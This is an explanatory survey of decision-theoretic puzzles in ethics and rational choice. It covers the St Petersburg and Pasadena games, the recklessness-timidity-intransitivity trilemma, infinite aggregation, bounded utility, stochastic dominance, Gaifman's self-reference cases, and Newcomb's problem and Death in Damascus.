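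The average welfare of the background population also determines whether new lives count as good. If it were 1.6 instead of 1, each new person at 1.5 would make the world slightly worse, and creating 10³² of them would be a catastrophe. With a large background population, the average view is therefore sensitive to the number of people affected, but a large number can count for or against creating them.

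Tarsney and Thomas prove similar results for several other views. "Variable value" views, on which extra lives matter less as the population grows, also converge to a critical-level view. Some egalitarian views converge to prioritarianism, an additive view that gives more weight to gains for people who are worse off. Suppose that half of a vast background population has welfare 0 and the other half has 2, and that value is total welfare minus a quarter of the average welfare gap between pairs of people, multiplied by the population size. If we add one person, almost all the inequality involving her is between her and the background population. Raising her welfare from −1 to 0 brings her closer to everyone else and adds 1.5 units of value, while raising it from 2 to 3 takes her further from everyone else and adds only 0.5.

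Convergence can also expose a view's faults. One proposal ranks people from worst off to best off and multiplies the weight of welfare by a constant, say 0.99, at each step up. If ten thousand unaffected people rank between two others, the better-off person's welfare gets about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ times the weight of the worse-off person's. A trivial gain for the worse-off person then outweighs almost any gain for the better-off one, even if the two began with nearly the same welfare.

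How much these results matter in practice depends on who belongs to the background. Tarsney and Thomas note that the Earth has recently held trillions of vertebrates and quintillions of insects at any one time. Someone might give insects little or no weight. Someone might also average only over people who will live in the future, which would remove the past from the background. Tarsney and Thomas accept that such versions of the average view pose a challenge.

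The background population must also be large compared with the populations in the options. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimates that a civilisation that settled the stars could support at least 10³² lives of a century each. Suppose you want to maximise expected average welfare, and 10¹² other people have welfare 1. You can either raise ten billion people from 1 to 2 or take a chance p of creating 10³² people at 1.5. However many people you create, the average rises by less than 0.5, so the gamble is better only if p is at least about 2 per cent. On the critical-level view, a p of 2 × 10⁻²² would be enough. Tarsney and Thomas's results therefore don't commit an average utilitarian to gambling on tiny chances of a vast future, although an additive view may.

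### A lottery over lives

Gambles over very large numbers of lives are difficult for additive views even when everyone agrees that the lives are good. The best-known gamble of this kind began as a puzzle about money. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, Nicolaus Bernoulli, a cousin of Daniel, introduced it in 1713. In its standard form, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that happens on toss n, the player wins 2ⁿ dollars. The expected winnings are

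½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which exceeds any finite sum, although the player has a three-in-four chance of winning no more than 4 dollars.

Daniel Bernoulli answered that an extra dollar matters less to a richer person. On the total view, this answer doesn't work if the prizes are good lives instead of dollars, because the millionth life adds as much value as the first. The gamble then has infinite expected value. A person who accepted this would give up any finite number of guaranteed lives to play it, even though half the time it creates only two.

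One reply is that nobody can offer unlimited prizes, and a limit greatly reduces the gamble's expected value. If the prize stops growing at 2³³ lives, or about 8.6 billion, the gamble is worth 34 lives on average. If it stops at 2¹⁰⁶, close to Bostrom's 10³², the gamble is worth 107. But this reply works only if you are certain that there is a limit. As the philosopher Alan Hájek and the psychologist Michael Smithson observed, any positive probability that the unlimited offer is genuine makes the expected value infinite again.

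Expected value also ranks simple options badly when it is infinite. A gamble that always creates one more life than the St Petersburg gamble is obviously better, yet both have the same infinite expected value. And since each play ends in a finite number of lives, a player who maximizes expected value would always swap her result for a fresh play, although she knows she would want to swap that result too.

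### The same chances for everyone

Unlimited gambles also cause a conflict between what is good for each person and what is good overall, even if every possible outcome contains finitely many people. Goodsell (2020), in *A St Petersburg Paradox for Risky Welfare Aggregation*, derives this conflict from two principles, Anteriority and Dominance. Under Anteriority, two prospects are equally good if every possible person has the same chance of existing in each and, given that she exists, the same chances of each level of welfare. This resembles Pareto indifference, but it also covers people who may never exist. Under Dominance, one prospect is better than another if, for every outcome, it is at least as likely to turn out at least that well, and for some outcomes it is more likely to.

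In Goodsell's example, God tosses a fair coin until it lands tails, which takes n tosses. She then presses either a red button or a blue one, with equal probability. A representative of Saturn has set the blue button to create 2ⁿ people there. You must choose which button will create 2ⁿ people on Jupiter. Everyone created will have an equally good life.

Pressing the red button makes people appear on exactly one of two planets, while pressing the blue one makes them appear on both or neither. Each possible person has the same chance of existing whichever button you press, so Anteriority implies that your choice makes no difference. But the probability of each total population size depends on which you press.

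| People created | Chance if you set the red button | Chance if you set the blue button |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 16 | 1/16 | 1/16 |

All later rows also match. The red button gives an even chance of two good lives where the blue button gives an even chance of none, so the red button is better by Dominance.

Limiting the number of tosses shows how this can happen. Suppose that God tosses the coin at most ten times and creates nobody if it never lands tails. Each choice then creates ten people on average. The blue button replaces the red button's even chance of creating two people with one chance in 2,048 of creating 2,048 people. Each chance adds one person to the average, so they balance. Without a limit, there is no largest outcome to make up for the missing chance of two people.

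Goodsell concludes that we must reject Anteriority. In his case, your decision about Jupiter depends on which button the representative of Saturn has set, although the two planets never interact. Anyone who accepts Dominance therefore has to admit that facts about distant people can matter. This weakens an objection to average utilitarianism by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought it absurd that the welfare of the ancient Egyptians could affect whether we should have children now.

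Limiting Anteriority to cases with finitely many possible people helps, but not if one person's welfare can be arbitrarily high. Goodsell imagines two people, Ann and Bob, who will certainly exist. Under one prospect, both get welfare 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Under the other, a fair coin decides which of them gets twice that amount and which gets 2.

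| Probability | Total if both get the same | Total if one gets more |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 4 + 2 = 6 |
| 1/4 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 8 + 2 = 10 |
| 1/8 | 8 + 8 = 16 | 16 + 2 = 18 |

Under the second prospect, each person still has a 1/2 chance of 2, a 1/4 chance of 4 and so on, but the total is always 2 units higher than under the first. A total utilitarian who satisfies Dominance must therefore violate Pareto indifference. Harsanyi's proof avoids this problem because it needs only lotteries with finitely many outcomes. Someone who wants to keep both principles for larger lotteries could put a limit on how well one life can go.

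### A sum that depends on its order

The expected value of the St Petersburg gamble is at least infinite in every order of addition. Nover and Hájek (2004), in *Vexing expectations*, devised a gamble, the Pasadena game, whose expectation doesn't exist at all. In its usual form, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads on toss n. The player gains 2ⁿ/n units if n is odd and loses that amount if n is even. The first four payoffs are +2, −2, about +2.67 and −4. Multiplying each by its probability gives

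1 − ½ + ⅓ − ¼ + …

Added in this order, the terms sum to about 0.69. But the gains alone add up to infinity, as do the losses, so the total depends on the order in which we add them.

| Order of addition, repeated forever | Total |
|---|---|
| One gain, one loss | 0.69 |
| Two gains, one loss | 1.04 |
| One gain, four losses | 0 |
| One gain, sixteen losses | −0.69 |

We can get any total we like by choosing the order in which we add the terms, even though every order includes every outcome exactly once. If the units are amounts of welfare, we therefore can't use the total view to decide whether the game is worth playing. An expectation weights outcomes by their probabilities, which gives us no reason to add the terms in the order of the tosses. Nover and Hájek reject the claim that one order is privileged.

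Another reply, proposed by Easwaran, uses a "weak expectation", roughly the figure that the average result of a long series of plays is very likely to be close to. For the Pasadena game this is 0.69. Alexander (2011) objects in *Expectations and choiceworthiness* that in a modified version of the game, the weak expectation may be a very poor guide to the value of playing once. Hájek and Nover (2006), who invented the Pasadena game, suggest in *Perplexing expectations* that extra axioms about preference might settle its value, since the existing ones leave it open.

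### Reckless, timid or intransitive

An additive view can also give strange advice about gambles with only two outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a person on her deathbed who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by 0.1 per cent, so she keeps accepting. She dies that night after 50,000 swaps, which have left her with less than a one in 10²¹ chance of any extra time.

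Beckstead and Thomas show that every view about such prospects must have one of three features:

- It is reckless: an arbitrarily small chance of some large enough finite payoff is better than any given payoff for certain.
- It is timid: in some cases, no increase in the payoff, however large, makes up for a slight fall in its probability.
- It is intransitive: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

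If a view isn't timid, a series of improvements like the devil's can reduce the probability of winning from 1 to any positive number. If the view is also transitive, it ranks the last ticket above the first, which makes it reckless. Maximising expected value is reckless exactly when value has no upper limit, so total utilitarians who maximise expected value are reckless about creating good lives. Weighting outcomes by rank, as Buchak does, doesn't avoid this. If a chance p has weight p², an agent will still give up a sure thing for any chance p, however small, of a prize more than 1/p² times as good.

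A defender of recklessness can point out that each of the devil's offers looks excellent, and that people have poor intuitions about very large numbers. In real life, someone who promises 10⁵⁰ years of happiness is probably lying, and we may carry this suspicion into examples that tell us to ignore it. Zhao's *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* defends maximising expected value by considering a whole series of decisions. All but the most risk-averse people would prefer a policy of choosing the highest expected value each time, because good and bad luck tend to even out. This is a good argument for ordinary risks, but a person who takes a million independent gambles, each with one chance in 10²⁰ of success, still has only about one chance in 10¹⁴ of ever winning.

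Recklessness also recreates the problems of the St Petersburg gamble, even for people who don't maximise expected utility. Given any first payoff, a reckless agent will find a second so large that a 1/2 chance of it is better than the first for certain, a third so large that a 1/4 chance of it is better than the second for certain, and so on. A gamble that offers all these chances together is better than each of its possible results.

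The problem is worse when payoffs can be infinite. Since an infinite payoff is better than any finite one, a reckless agent should prefer any chance of it to any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants have reached the limits of technology and are almost sure that infinite value is impossible. They can build a utopia or spend their resources on research into infinite value. If they are reckless, they will probably choose the research and continue it until they are certain that infinite value is impossible.

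People who reject transitivity can agree that every swap is an improvement and still deny that the last ticket is better than the first, so their position fits most people's reactions to the story better than the other two. But if the dying woman also prefers her first ticket to her last, her preferences are circular, and the devil could lead her back to where she started while charging her a small fee at each step. Savage felt he had to revise such preferences when he found them in himself. Beckstead and Thomas don't favour giving up transitivity, though they think their argument makes it fair to take that option more seriously.

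Someone who thinks a timid view is probably right may still find it hard to avoid recklessness. Suppose she is unsure which moral theory is true, maximises expected utility over this uncertainty, and follows her theories whenever they agree. Harsanyi's theorem, applied to theories instead of people, then implies that her utility function is a weighted sum of theirs. If any theory with a positive weight has an unbounded utility function, hers is unbounded too. Beckstead and Thomas note that this could equally be a reason to handle moral uncertainty differently.

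### Infinitely many people

So far, every outcome has contained finitely many people. Hong and Russell (2024), in *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation*, note that physicists take seriously the hypothesis that space is infinite, and that if it is, there are almost surely infinitely many people. Totals and averages then often fail to distinguish between outcomes, and even very weak principles about welfare can conflict.

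Suppose a hotel has a room for every whole number, including zero and the negative numbers. The guests in rooms 1, 2, 3 and so on each have a cake, and the others have none. The manager now gives a cake to the guest in room 0. One person is better off and nobody is worse off, so the outcome is better according to a natural version of the Pareto principle. But the pattern of cakes has only shifted by one room. We can match each guest in the first outcome with the guest one room down in the second, and both have the same amount of cake. If it doesn't matter who is where, the two outcomes are equally good.

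The conflict depends on rearranging infinitely many guests. No finite number of swaps between pairs of guests turns the first outcome into the second. One could therefore keep the Pareto principle and require indifference only to finite rearrangements. One could then compare outcomes by adding up gains and losses instead of welfare levels. In the hotel, the guests gain one cake in total and lose nothing, so the second outcome is better.

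This works for known outcomes, but Hong and Russell show that it isn't enough under risk. In one of their cases, an infinite hotel divides its guests into a red team and a blue team. Each team contains a group of 2 people, a group of 16, a group of 512 and so on, with 2 to the power n² people in group n. The hotel tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and chooses between two games:

- In the first game, another coin picks a team. If heads first comes up on toss n, everyone in that team's group n gets a cake.
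- In the second game, nobody gets a cake if heads comes up on the first toss. If heads first comes up on toss n + 1, everyone in group n of both teams gets a cake.

| First heads | Cakes in the first game | Cakes in the second game |
|---|---|---|
| Toss 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Toss 2 | 16 | 4 |
| Toss 3 | 512 | 32 |

Each guest in group n has a probability of 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ of getting a cake in either game, and so should be indifferent between them. Yet the first game produces more cakes however the coins land. The Pareto principle therefore requires the hotel to treat the games as equally good, while statewise dominance requires it to prefer the first. In the court case, Ann and Ben faced a similar conflict because they had different beliefs, but the hotel's guests agree about every probability.

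Hong and Russell's general theorem relies only on weak assumptions about when larger benefits for others, or in other states, can make up for a loss. It doesn't require a numerical measure of welfare or the maximisation of expected value. Many risk-averse theories, and many that ignore small probabilities, satisfy the assumption about states, so adopting one of them doesn't avoid the conflict.

### Putting a ceiling on utility

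The most familiar way to avoid recklessness is to give utility an upper limit. The continuity axiom provides a stronger reason for this than the wish to escape a paradox. If the St Petersburg gamble is among the options, the axiom requires that some chance of playing it, and otherwise getting nothing, be exactly as good as two lives for certain. With unbounded utility no such chance exists, because any positive chance of playing a gamble with infinite expected utility also has infinite expected utility. Savage's postulates also imply bounded utility, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia. Since utility needn't measure welfare, a person can accept that total welfare has no limit while her utility levels off as welfare grows.

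A ceiling on utility makes the expected utility of the St Petersburg gamble finite and, if losses are also limited, gives every Pasadena game a definite value. But it also causes trouble in less exotic cases. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a raffle that saves 1,000 lives with probability 0.1. Someone alters it so that, when it pays out, it saves 10,000 lives 99 times in 100 and 999 lives otherwise. A second change replaces these numbers with 100,000 and 998, and so on. When the raffle pays out, each change is 99 times likelier to multiply the number of lives saved by ten than to reduce it by one. After a thousand changes, the raffle saves 10¹⁰⁰³ lives with probability 0.099 and otherwise nobody. Anyone who prefers the original raffle to this one must reject one of the changes or give up transitivity.

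Levelling off also makes her decisions depend on people she can't affect. Suppose utility is N/(N + 10¹⁰), where N is the number of good lives in all of history. Historical records suggest that there have been 10¹³ good lives, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the records are false and the number is only 10¹⁰. She must choose between an option that creates a billion good lives only if the records are true and one that creates five million only if they are false. The first adds about 1.00 × 10⁻⁷ to expected utility and the second about 1.25 × 10⁻⁷, so she should choose the second. The first would create 200 times as many lives and is 999 times as likely to succeed, but she rejects it because of what may have happened in the distant past. Beckstead and Thomas describe a similar case, in which a utopia's historians can't rule out a conspiracy to hide past horrors.

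Raising the ceiling would make this case harmless, but a similar one would arise with larger numbers. The axioms require a limit but don't determine where it should be. A lower limit on the value of bad outcomes seems even harder to defend, since it implies that after enough suffering, further suffering hardly matters.

Ignoring very improbable outcomes doesn't avoid these difficulties either. If we describe outcomes in enough detail, each one is so improbable that we would have to ignore all of them. Beckstead and Thomas's improved version of this rule ignores only the extreme ends of a gamble's range of outcomes, except to break ties. But near the threshold, it makes a tiny change in probability more important than any number of lives. Creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the threshold would be no better than creating one life with a probability just above it.

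### Requiring only stochastic dominance

Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, proposes that rational agents need only avoid stochastically dominated options, a principle Goodsell calls Dominance, and needn't maximise any expectation. An agent who follows this principle will prefer a St Petersburg gamble with an extra life to the ordinary one, without giving either gamble an expected value.

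The proposal seems at first to permit too much. Suppose you can save one life for certain or take an even chance of saving three. The sure option is more likely to save at least one, and the gamble is more likely to save at least two, so neither dominates the other. The proposal therefore permits either choice, and would still do so if the gamble could save a million.

Tarsney argues that this changes if you care about the total value in the world and don't know how much there is apart from your choice. Let B be this background value, in units of one life saved. It may be negative if suffering outweighs everything good, and it doesn't depend on what you do or on whether the gamble succeeds. Now pick any target total T and compare how likely each option is to reach it:

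- Only the sure option reaches T if the gamble fails and B is T − 1.
- Only the gamble reaches T if it succeeds and B is T − 2 or T − 3.
- In all other cases, both options reach T or both fall short.

Success and failure are equally likely, so the gamble has at least as good a chance of reaching T if

P(B = T − 2) + P(B = T − 3) ≥ P(B = T − 1).

If this holds for every T, and strictly for some, the gamble dominates and you should take it. A sufficient condition is that each value of B is at least 62 per cent as probable as the value one unit higher, because 0.62 + 0.62² is slightly more than 1. Someone whose uncertainty about the world's value extends over millions of units can easily meet this condition if her probabilities don't fall too fast at the extremes. The probabilities in a bell curve eventually do fall too fast, but if its standard deviation is 1,000 units, the condition first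 fails about 480 standard deviations below the centre.

Tarsney proves more generally that, with enough background uncertainty, an option with a higher expected value comes to dominate one with a lower expected value. So in many ordinary decisions, an agent whose only rule is to avoid dominated options will choose as if she were maximising expected value.

Gambles on tiny probabilities need far more background uncertainty to dominate. Suppose the alternative to saving one life is one chance in 10²⁰ of saving 10²² lives, which saves 100 lives on average. The long shot must succeed to reach a target that the sure option misses, so the probability of this is at most 10⁻²⁰. The sure option reaches a target that the long shot misses whenever B is exactly one unit short of the target and the long shot fails, which it almost certainly will. The long shot can therefore dominate only if no single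 value of B has a probability above about 10⁻²⁰. If any value is more probable than that, you may save the one life.

This gives a principled reason to treat ordinary risks and extreme long shots differently, without a fixed threshold for small probabilities. But the dividing line depends on how uncertain you are about the rest of the universe. If your probabilities for B fall off exponentially on both sides of the centre, with an average error of 2 × 10²⁰ units, the long shot dominates after all. Someone who counts the welfare of insects, or thinks that distant galaxies may be full of life, could easily be that uncertain, and would then have to choose the long shot over the certain life.

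Tarsney defends the idea that background uncertainty can affect what someone ought to do, but this idea conflicts with the reasoning behind Savage's sure-thing principle. When the choice is between saving one life for sure and an even chance of saving three, neither option would dominate if you learned the exact value of B, whatever it was, so you would be permitted to save the one life. But while you don't know the value, you have to take the gamble. An agent who would prefer the sure life whatever she learned about B must therefore reverse her preference when she doesn't know it.

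## Can a decision rule take account of the agent's own choice?

In every problem so far, the agent could treat her choice as separate from the uncertain facts. Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, examines problems in which making a choice affects whether the reasons for it were good. In the worst of them, every option looks like a mistake as soon as the agent settles on it.

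### A bonus for choosing irrationally

Mr Z puts two boxes in front of Adam, each containing 10 dollars. Adam may take the left-hand box or both boxes. Mr Z promises Adam a bonus of 100 dollars if Adam acts irrationally. Adam trusts Mr Z completely and believes that Mr Z reasons perfectly.

Without the bonus, Adam should obviously take both boxes, so he considers taking only one as the irrational choice. But taking one box because he expects 110 dollars instead of 20 is rational, so he earns no bonus and gets only 10. Adam then wonders whether taking both boxes has become the irrational choice. If he takes them expecting 120 dollars, that is rational too, and he gets only 20. Choosing either option in order to get the bonus makes the choice rational, so he doesn't get the bonus.

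The puzzle resembles the Liar sentence, "This sentence is not true". If the sentence is true, then it isn't true, and if it isn't true, then it describes itself correctly and is true. One way out is to deny that it has any truth value, because we would have to find out whether it is true before we could find out whether it is true. Adam's problem is similarly circular, because an option earns the bonus only if choosing it is irrational, and whether choosing it is irrational depends on whether he expects it to earn the bonus.

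Adam might give up on the bonus and take both boxes, but then the loop starts again. If taking both is the only rational choice, taking one is irrational and should earn the bonus after all. The matching problem in logic is the Strengthened Liar: if the sentence has no truth value, then it isn't true, which is what it seemed to claim. Gaifman answers that a sentence without truth conditions makes no claim, so it hasn't turned out to be true. Likewise, Mr Z's offer gives a deliberating Adam no condition he could try to meet, so he should ignore it and take his 20 dollars. Tossing a coin wouldn't help, since if tossing were rational it would earn no bonus, and he would do better to take both boxes for certain.

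Some of Gaifman's colleagues told him that Mr Z had set up an inconsistent game. The bonus is worth more than anything else on offer, so Mr Z seems to be telling Adam that he will maximise his utility if and only if he acts so as not to maximise it. Gaifman replies that the contradiction follows only if Adam can reach the bonus by reasoning, which he can't. The rules are consistent because they fix a payment for anything Adam might do. If he takes one box on a whim, believing it to be the worse choice, he will get 110 dollars. An onlooker can check afterwards whether Adam met the condition for the bonus, but Adam can't use that condition to decide what to do.

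This reply refutes the charge of inconsistency, but its awkward consequence is that the careful reasoner gets 20 dollars while the whimsical one gets 110. Reasoning more carefully wouldn't eliminate the difference.

A companion puzzle suggests that the circularity causes the trouble and the contradiction only results from it. Suppose Mr Z offers the 100 dollars for acting rationally. Adam takes both boxes, expects the bonus and gets it, without contradiction. Yet the bonus shouldn't make him try any harder to get both boxes. If the right-hand box were locked and a locksmith charged 11 dollars to open it, paying would be irrational because the box holds only 10 dollars, and Adam would lose the bonus as well.

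### Cassandra's forecast

Gaifman's other main example is more realistic. Eve's friend Clive asks her for a $1,000 loan and promises to repay it with $500 in interest. For Eve, refusing has utility 0. Lending has utility 13 if Clive keeps his promise, 7 if he returns only the loan, and −16 if the money is lost. Left to herself, Eve would lend him the money.

Then Eve meets Cassandra, who has an excellent record of predicting what people will do. Cassandra warns her that Clive probably won't keep his promise. She also predicts that Eve, being a good soul, will lend him the money anyway. Eve averages her own probabilities with Cassandra's, weighting Cassandra's according to her record.

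| Whose probabilities | Promise kept (13) | Loan returned only (7) | Money lost (−16) | Expected utility of lending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eve's own | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 8.90 |
| Cassandra's | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | −3.30 |
| Average, Cassandra's weight 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.42 | −0.86 |
| Average, Cassandra's weight 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

Cassandra's weight starts at 0.8, so Eve should refuse to lend. But if she refuses, Cassandra's prediction about her is false. That lowers Cassandra's weight to 0.7, where Eve should lend. If she lends, the prediction is true, Cassandra's weight rises above 0.8, and Eve should refuse.

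The loop arises only if Eve's choice changes Cassandra's weight enough to reverse the decision. Lending has an expected utility of zero when that weight is about 0.73, so if refusing lowered it only to 0.75, Eve could refuse and have no reason to change her mind. One more success or failure would hardly change the weight of an expert with thousands of past predictions, so with such an expert Eve would face a loop only if the decision was already very close.

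The loop can also arise without averaging probabilities. In another of Gaifman's examples, Eve follows the advice of anyone who has been right in at least 80 per cent of five or more predictions, and otherwise follows her heart, which tells her to lend. Cassandra has been right seven times out of eight. If Eve refuses, Cassandra's record falls to seven out of nine, or 78 per cent, so Eve should have followed her heart and lent. If she lends, the record rises to eight out of nine, so she should have followed Cassandra's advice and refused.

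Gaifman's solution is that Eve can't let Cassandra's advice guide her choice and also count that choice as evidence of how good the advice is. She should leave the weight at 0.8, refuse the loan, and add the failed prediction to Cassandra's record for next time. She loses very little by doing this, since the only evidence she gives up wouldn't exist until she had decided.

### Reasons that refer to the choosing

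Gaifman generalises this into a principle of acyclicity. An agent's reasons for choosing an option may refer to any of the available options, but they may not refer essentially to her own choosing among them. If Mr Z offers you 100 dollars to open a window, the money is a reason to open it. If he offers you 100 dollars for *choosing* to open it, you can't produce the intention for the sake of having it, so you can only open the window and make it obvious that you meant to.

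He allows one exception, for signalling. You might go to the airport to meet a friend who could easily get home alone, because you want her to know that you chose to come. Your reason does refer to your choice, but as something she will have a belief about.

In terms of probability, the agent first decides which facts her choice does not affect. Her prior must then make those facts independent of her choice. Eve doesn't think that lending money would make Cassandra a better judge of character, so her prior must treat Cassandra's skill as independent of the loan. The principle also forbids Eve to use any estimate of how likely she is to lend. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi had already reached similar conclusions in other ways.

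In 2016, the philosopher Stamatios Gerogiorgakis offered a counterexample based on an ancient puzzle that Spalding (2025) retells in *What Logic And Game Theory Says About The Crocodile Paradox*. A crocodile has snatched a child and promises to return it if the parents correctly predict whether it will. The crocodile can keep its word either way if they predict that it will return the child, but not if they predict that it will eat the child. Eating the child would make that prediction correct, so the crocodile ought to have returned the child, but doing so would make the prediction wrong.

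Gerogiorgakis turns the puzzle into a game. In its Nash equilibrium, where neither side would gain by changing only its own strategy, the parents predict that the crocodile will eat the child, and it does. The parents can choose this prediction without estimating how likely they are to choose it, so they obey the rules of Gaifman and Spohn but still end up in a loop.

The crocodile example shows that obeying Gaifman's principle doesn't guarantee a stable choice. It is a weaker refutation than the Mr Z example, because Mr Z can always pay what his rules require, whereas the crocodile can't keep its promise once the parents have predicted the worst. The complaint that somebody has set up an impossible game therefore seems fair here, although it failed against Mr Z.

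### Can you predict what you are about to choose?

The ban on predicting one's own choice is the most disputed part of this approach. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, defends it with an argument about betting. Suppose you are choosing between red and white wine and prefer the red. You should be willing to pay anything up to a dollar for a ticket that pays a dollar if you choose red, because you can win the dollar by choosing the wine you already prefer. If the most you would pay measures your probability of choosing red, you are certain that you will choose it. But Levi thinks an option you are certain not to take is no longer open to you. Only your best options would then be open, so a theory of rational choice would have nothing to rule out.

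Levi argues that an agent can't use probabilities for her own choices to calculate expected utilities, and that without this use they have no role in deliberation, though he doesn't claim that such probabilities are impossible. Spohn similarly argues that a person deciding what to do needs to know what each act would lead to and how much she would like the result, but not how likely she is to choose that act.

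Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), rejects nearly every step. The price of the ticket shows which wine you prefer, not how confident you are that you will choose it. A bet can also change how confident you should be in the event you are betting on. Hájek is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would be much less confident if a million dollars depended on it. You can be certain that you won't drink a glass of petrol even though you are able to drink it. While you are still working out which option is best, you can already be certain that you will choose it.

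He adds that the ban would extend to other events. Suppose a man is deciding between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and believes his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he may not assign a probability to going to Iraq, he may not assign one to his wife's worrying either. He also may not assign one to his twin's choice if he thinks they always choose alike.

These objections are stronger against a ban on having the probabilities than against Levi's claim that they have no use in deliberation. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, argue that much of the dispute is about words. Frank Ramsey, writing in the 1920s, defined degrees of belief by the gambles a person would accept. On his theory, a bet on your own present choice only adds a prize to one of your options, so it can't measure a belief. The philosopher James Joyce, a critic of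 Levi, counts an intention to do something as a kind of belief about what one will do, so on his view agents do have beliefs about their present choices. Yet Joyce agrees that a deliberating agent may ignore any evidence about what she is likely to do. For example, a person who has ordered red wine on a hundred previous evenings can decide what to drink tonight without consulting that record.

*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers whether an onlooker with full information about an agent who uses no random device could always predict what she will do. The difficult case is an agent who does the opposite of any prediction she sees. The onlooker may predict her choice correctly if he keeps the prediction from her, but any prediction he shows her will be wrong.

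Spohn is right that the probability of a choice makes no difference when the facts have nothing to do with that choice. The cook's probability of using the saucer doesn't affect the expected utility of using it, because her choice is no evidence about the egg. In other problems, an agent's choice is evidence about facts she can't change, and there the dispute has practical consequences.

### Newcomb's problem

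The best-known problem of this kind involves another pair of boxes, an open one containing 1,000 dollars and a closed one containing either a million dollars or nothing. You may take the closed box alone or both boxes. A predictor with a very good record has already forecast your choice, and put the million in the closed box only if it expected you to take that box alone.

There are two ways to calculate expected utility here. Evidential decision theory weights each outcome by its probability given that you perform the act. Causal decision theory weights it by your probability for each hypothesis about what the act would bring about. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, writes the causal version as

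U(A) = Σ P(K) u(A, K),

where each K is a full description of how the things you care about might depend on what you do. In this problem, there is one hypothesis on which the closed box is full and another on which it is empty. Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time whichever choice people make, utility is proportional to money, and q is your probability that the closed box is full.

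| Act | Evidential expected value | Causal expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box | 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 | 1,000,000q |
| Take both | 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000 | 1,000,000q + 1,000 |

The evidential theory recommends taking only the closed box, as it would for any predictor who is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time. The causal theory recommends taking both boxes whatever q is, because taking the open box can't change what is in the closed one. Savage's theory also recommends both if the columns of its table are "full" and "empty", because the probability it assigns to each column doesn't depend on the act.

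Gaifman's principle alone doesn't settle the matter. He removes the predictor, whose forecast adds needless circularity, and imagines Eve watching a long series of trials in which people who take one box nearly always find it full and people who take both nearly always find it empty. If she judges that her choice has no bearing on the contents, the principle forbids her to treat it as evidence about them, and she should take both. But Gaifman doubts that she could maintain this judgement after enough trials, because people who take one box are getting rich and she is free to do the same. He concludes that the contents depend on her choice in the sense that matters to an agent, even though they are already fixed, and that she should take one box.

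Gaifman compares a person who keeps taking both boxes to a gambler who has seen a coin land tails 90 times in 100 and still bets at even odds because the coin looks symmetrical. The comparison seems unfair. The gambler has the wrong probability for the next toss, but someone who takes both boxes may correctly expect to find the closed one empty. She denies only that leaving the open box would have filled the closed one. Gaifman himself points out that if Eve's friends could see into the closed box, they would want her to take both, whatever they saw. The trials do show that it is better to be the kind of person who takes one box. A causal theorist can agree, and would gladly become that kind of person before the predictor made its forecast.

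### An appointment in Damascus

A causal theorist facing Newcomb's problem can hardly avoid having an opinion about how likely she is to take one box, though she never has to state it. If she thinks the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time whichever choice she makes, and that the closed box is full with probability 1/2, then she must also think that she will take one box with probability 1/2. But this opinion doesn't affect her decision, because taking both boxes is always worth 1,000 dollars more.

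In a problem that the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in 1978, a man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death has an appointment with him tomorrow. The man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death has already forecast which city the man will be in, has written it in his appointment book, and will go there.

Suppose Death's forecasts are right 99 per cent of the time whether the man flees or stays, surviving has utility 1 and dying has utility 0, and the journey reduces utility by 0.1 whether or not he survives. Let p be the man's probability that he will flee. The probability that Death will be in Damascus is 0.99(1 − p) + 0.01p, or 0.99 − 0.98p. The causal expected utilities are 0.89 − 0.98p for fleeing and 0.01 + 0.98p for staying.

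| Probability of fleeing (p) | Value of fleeing | Value of staying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 1 | −0.09 | 0.99 |

If the man expects to stay, Death is probably coming to Damascus, so he should flee. But as he becomes more inclined to flee, Death is more likely to be going to Aleppo, so he should stay. The evidential theory avoids this reversal because it assigns staying a value of 0.01 and fleeing a value of −0.09, whatever p is. It therefore recommends staying.

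### Deciding and then looking again

Richard Jeffrey, who developed evidential decision theory, proposed that an agent should choose a ratifiable option, meaning one she would still favour if she supposed that she had finally decided on it. To test an option, she supposes that she has decided on it, revises her probabilities for the facts accordingly, and asks whether some other act would now do better. The test makes sense because she could decide on one option and perform another, for instance if her hand slipped on the way to the boxes.

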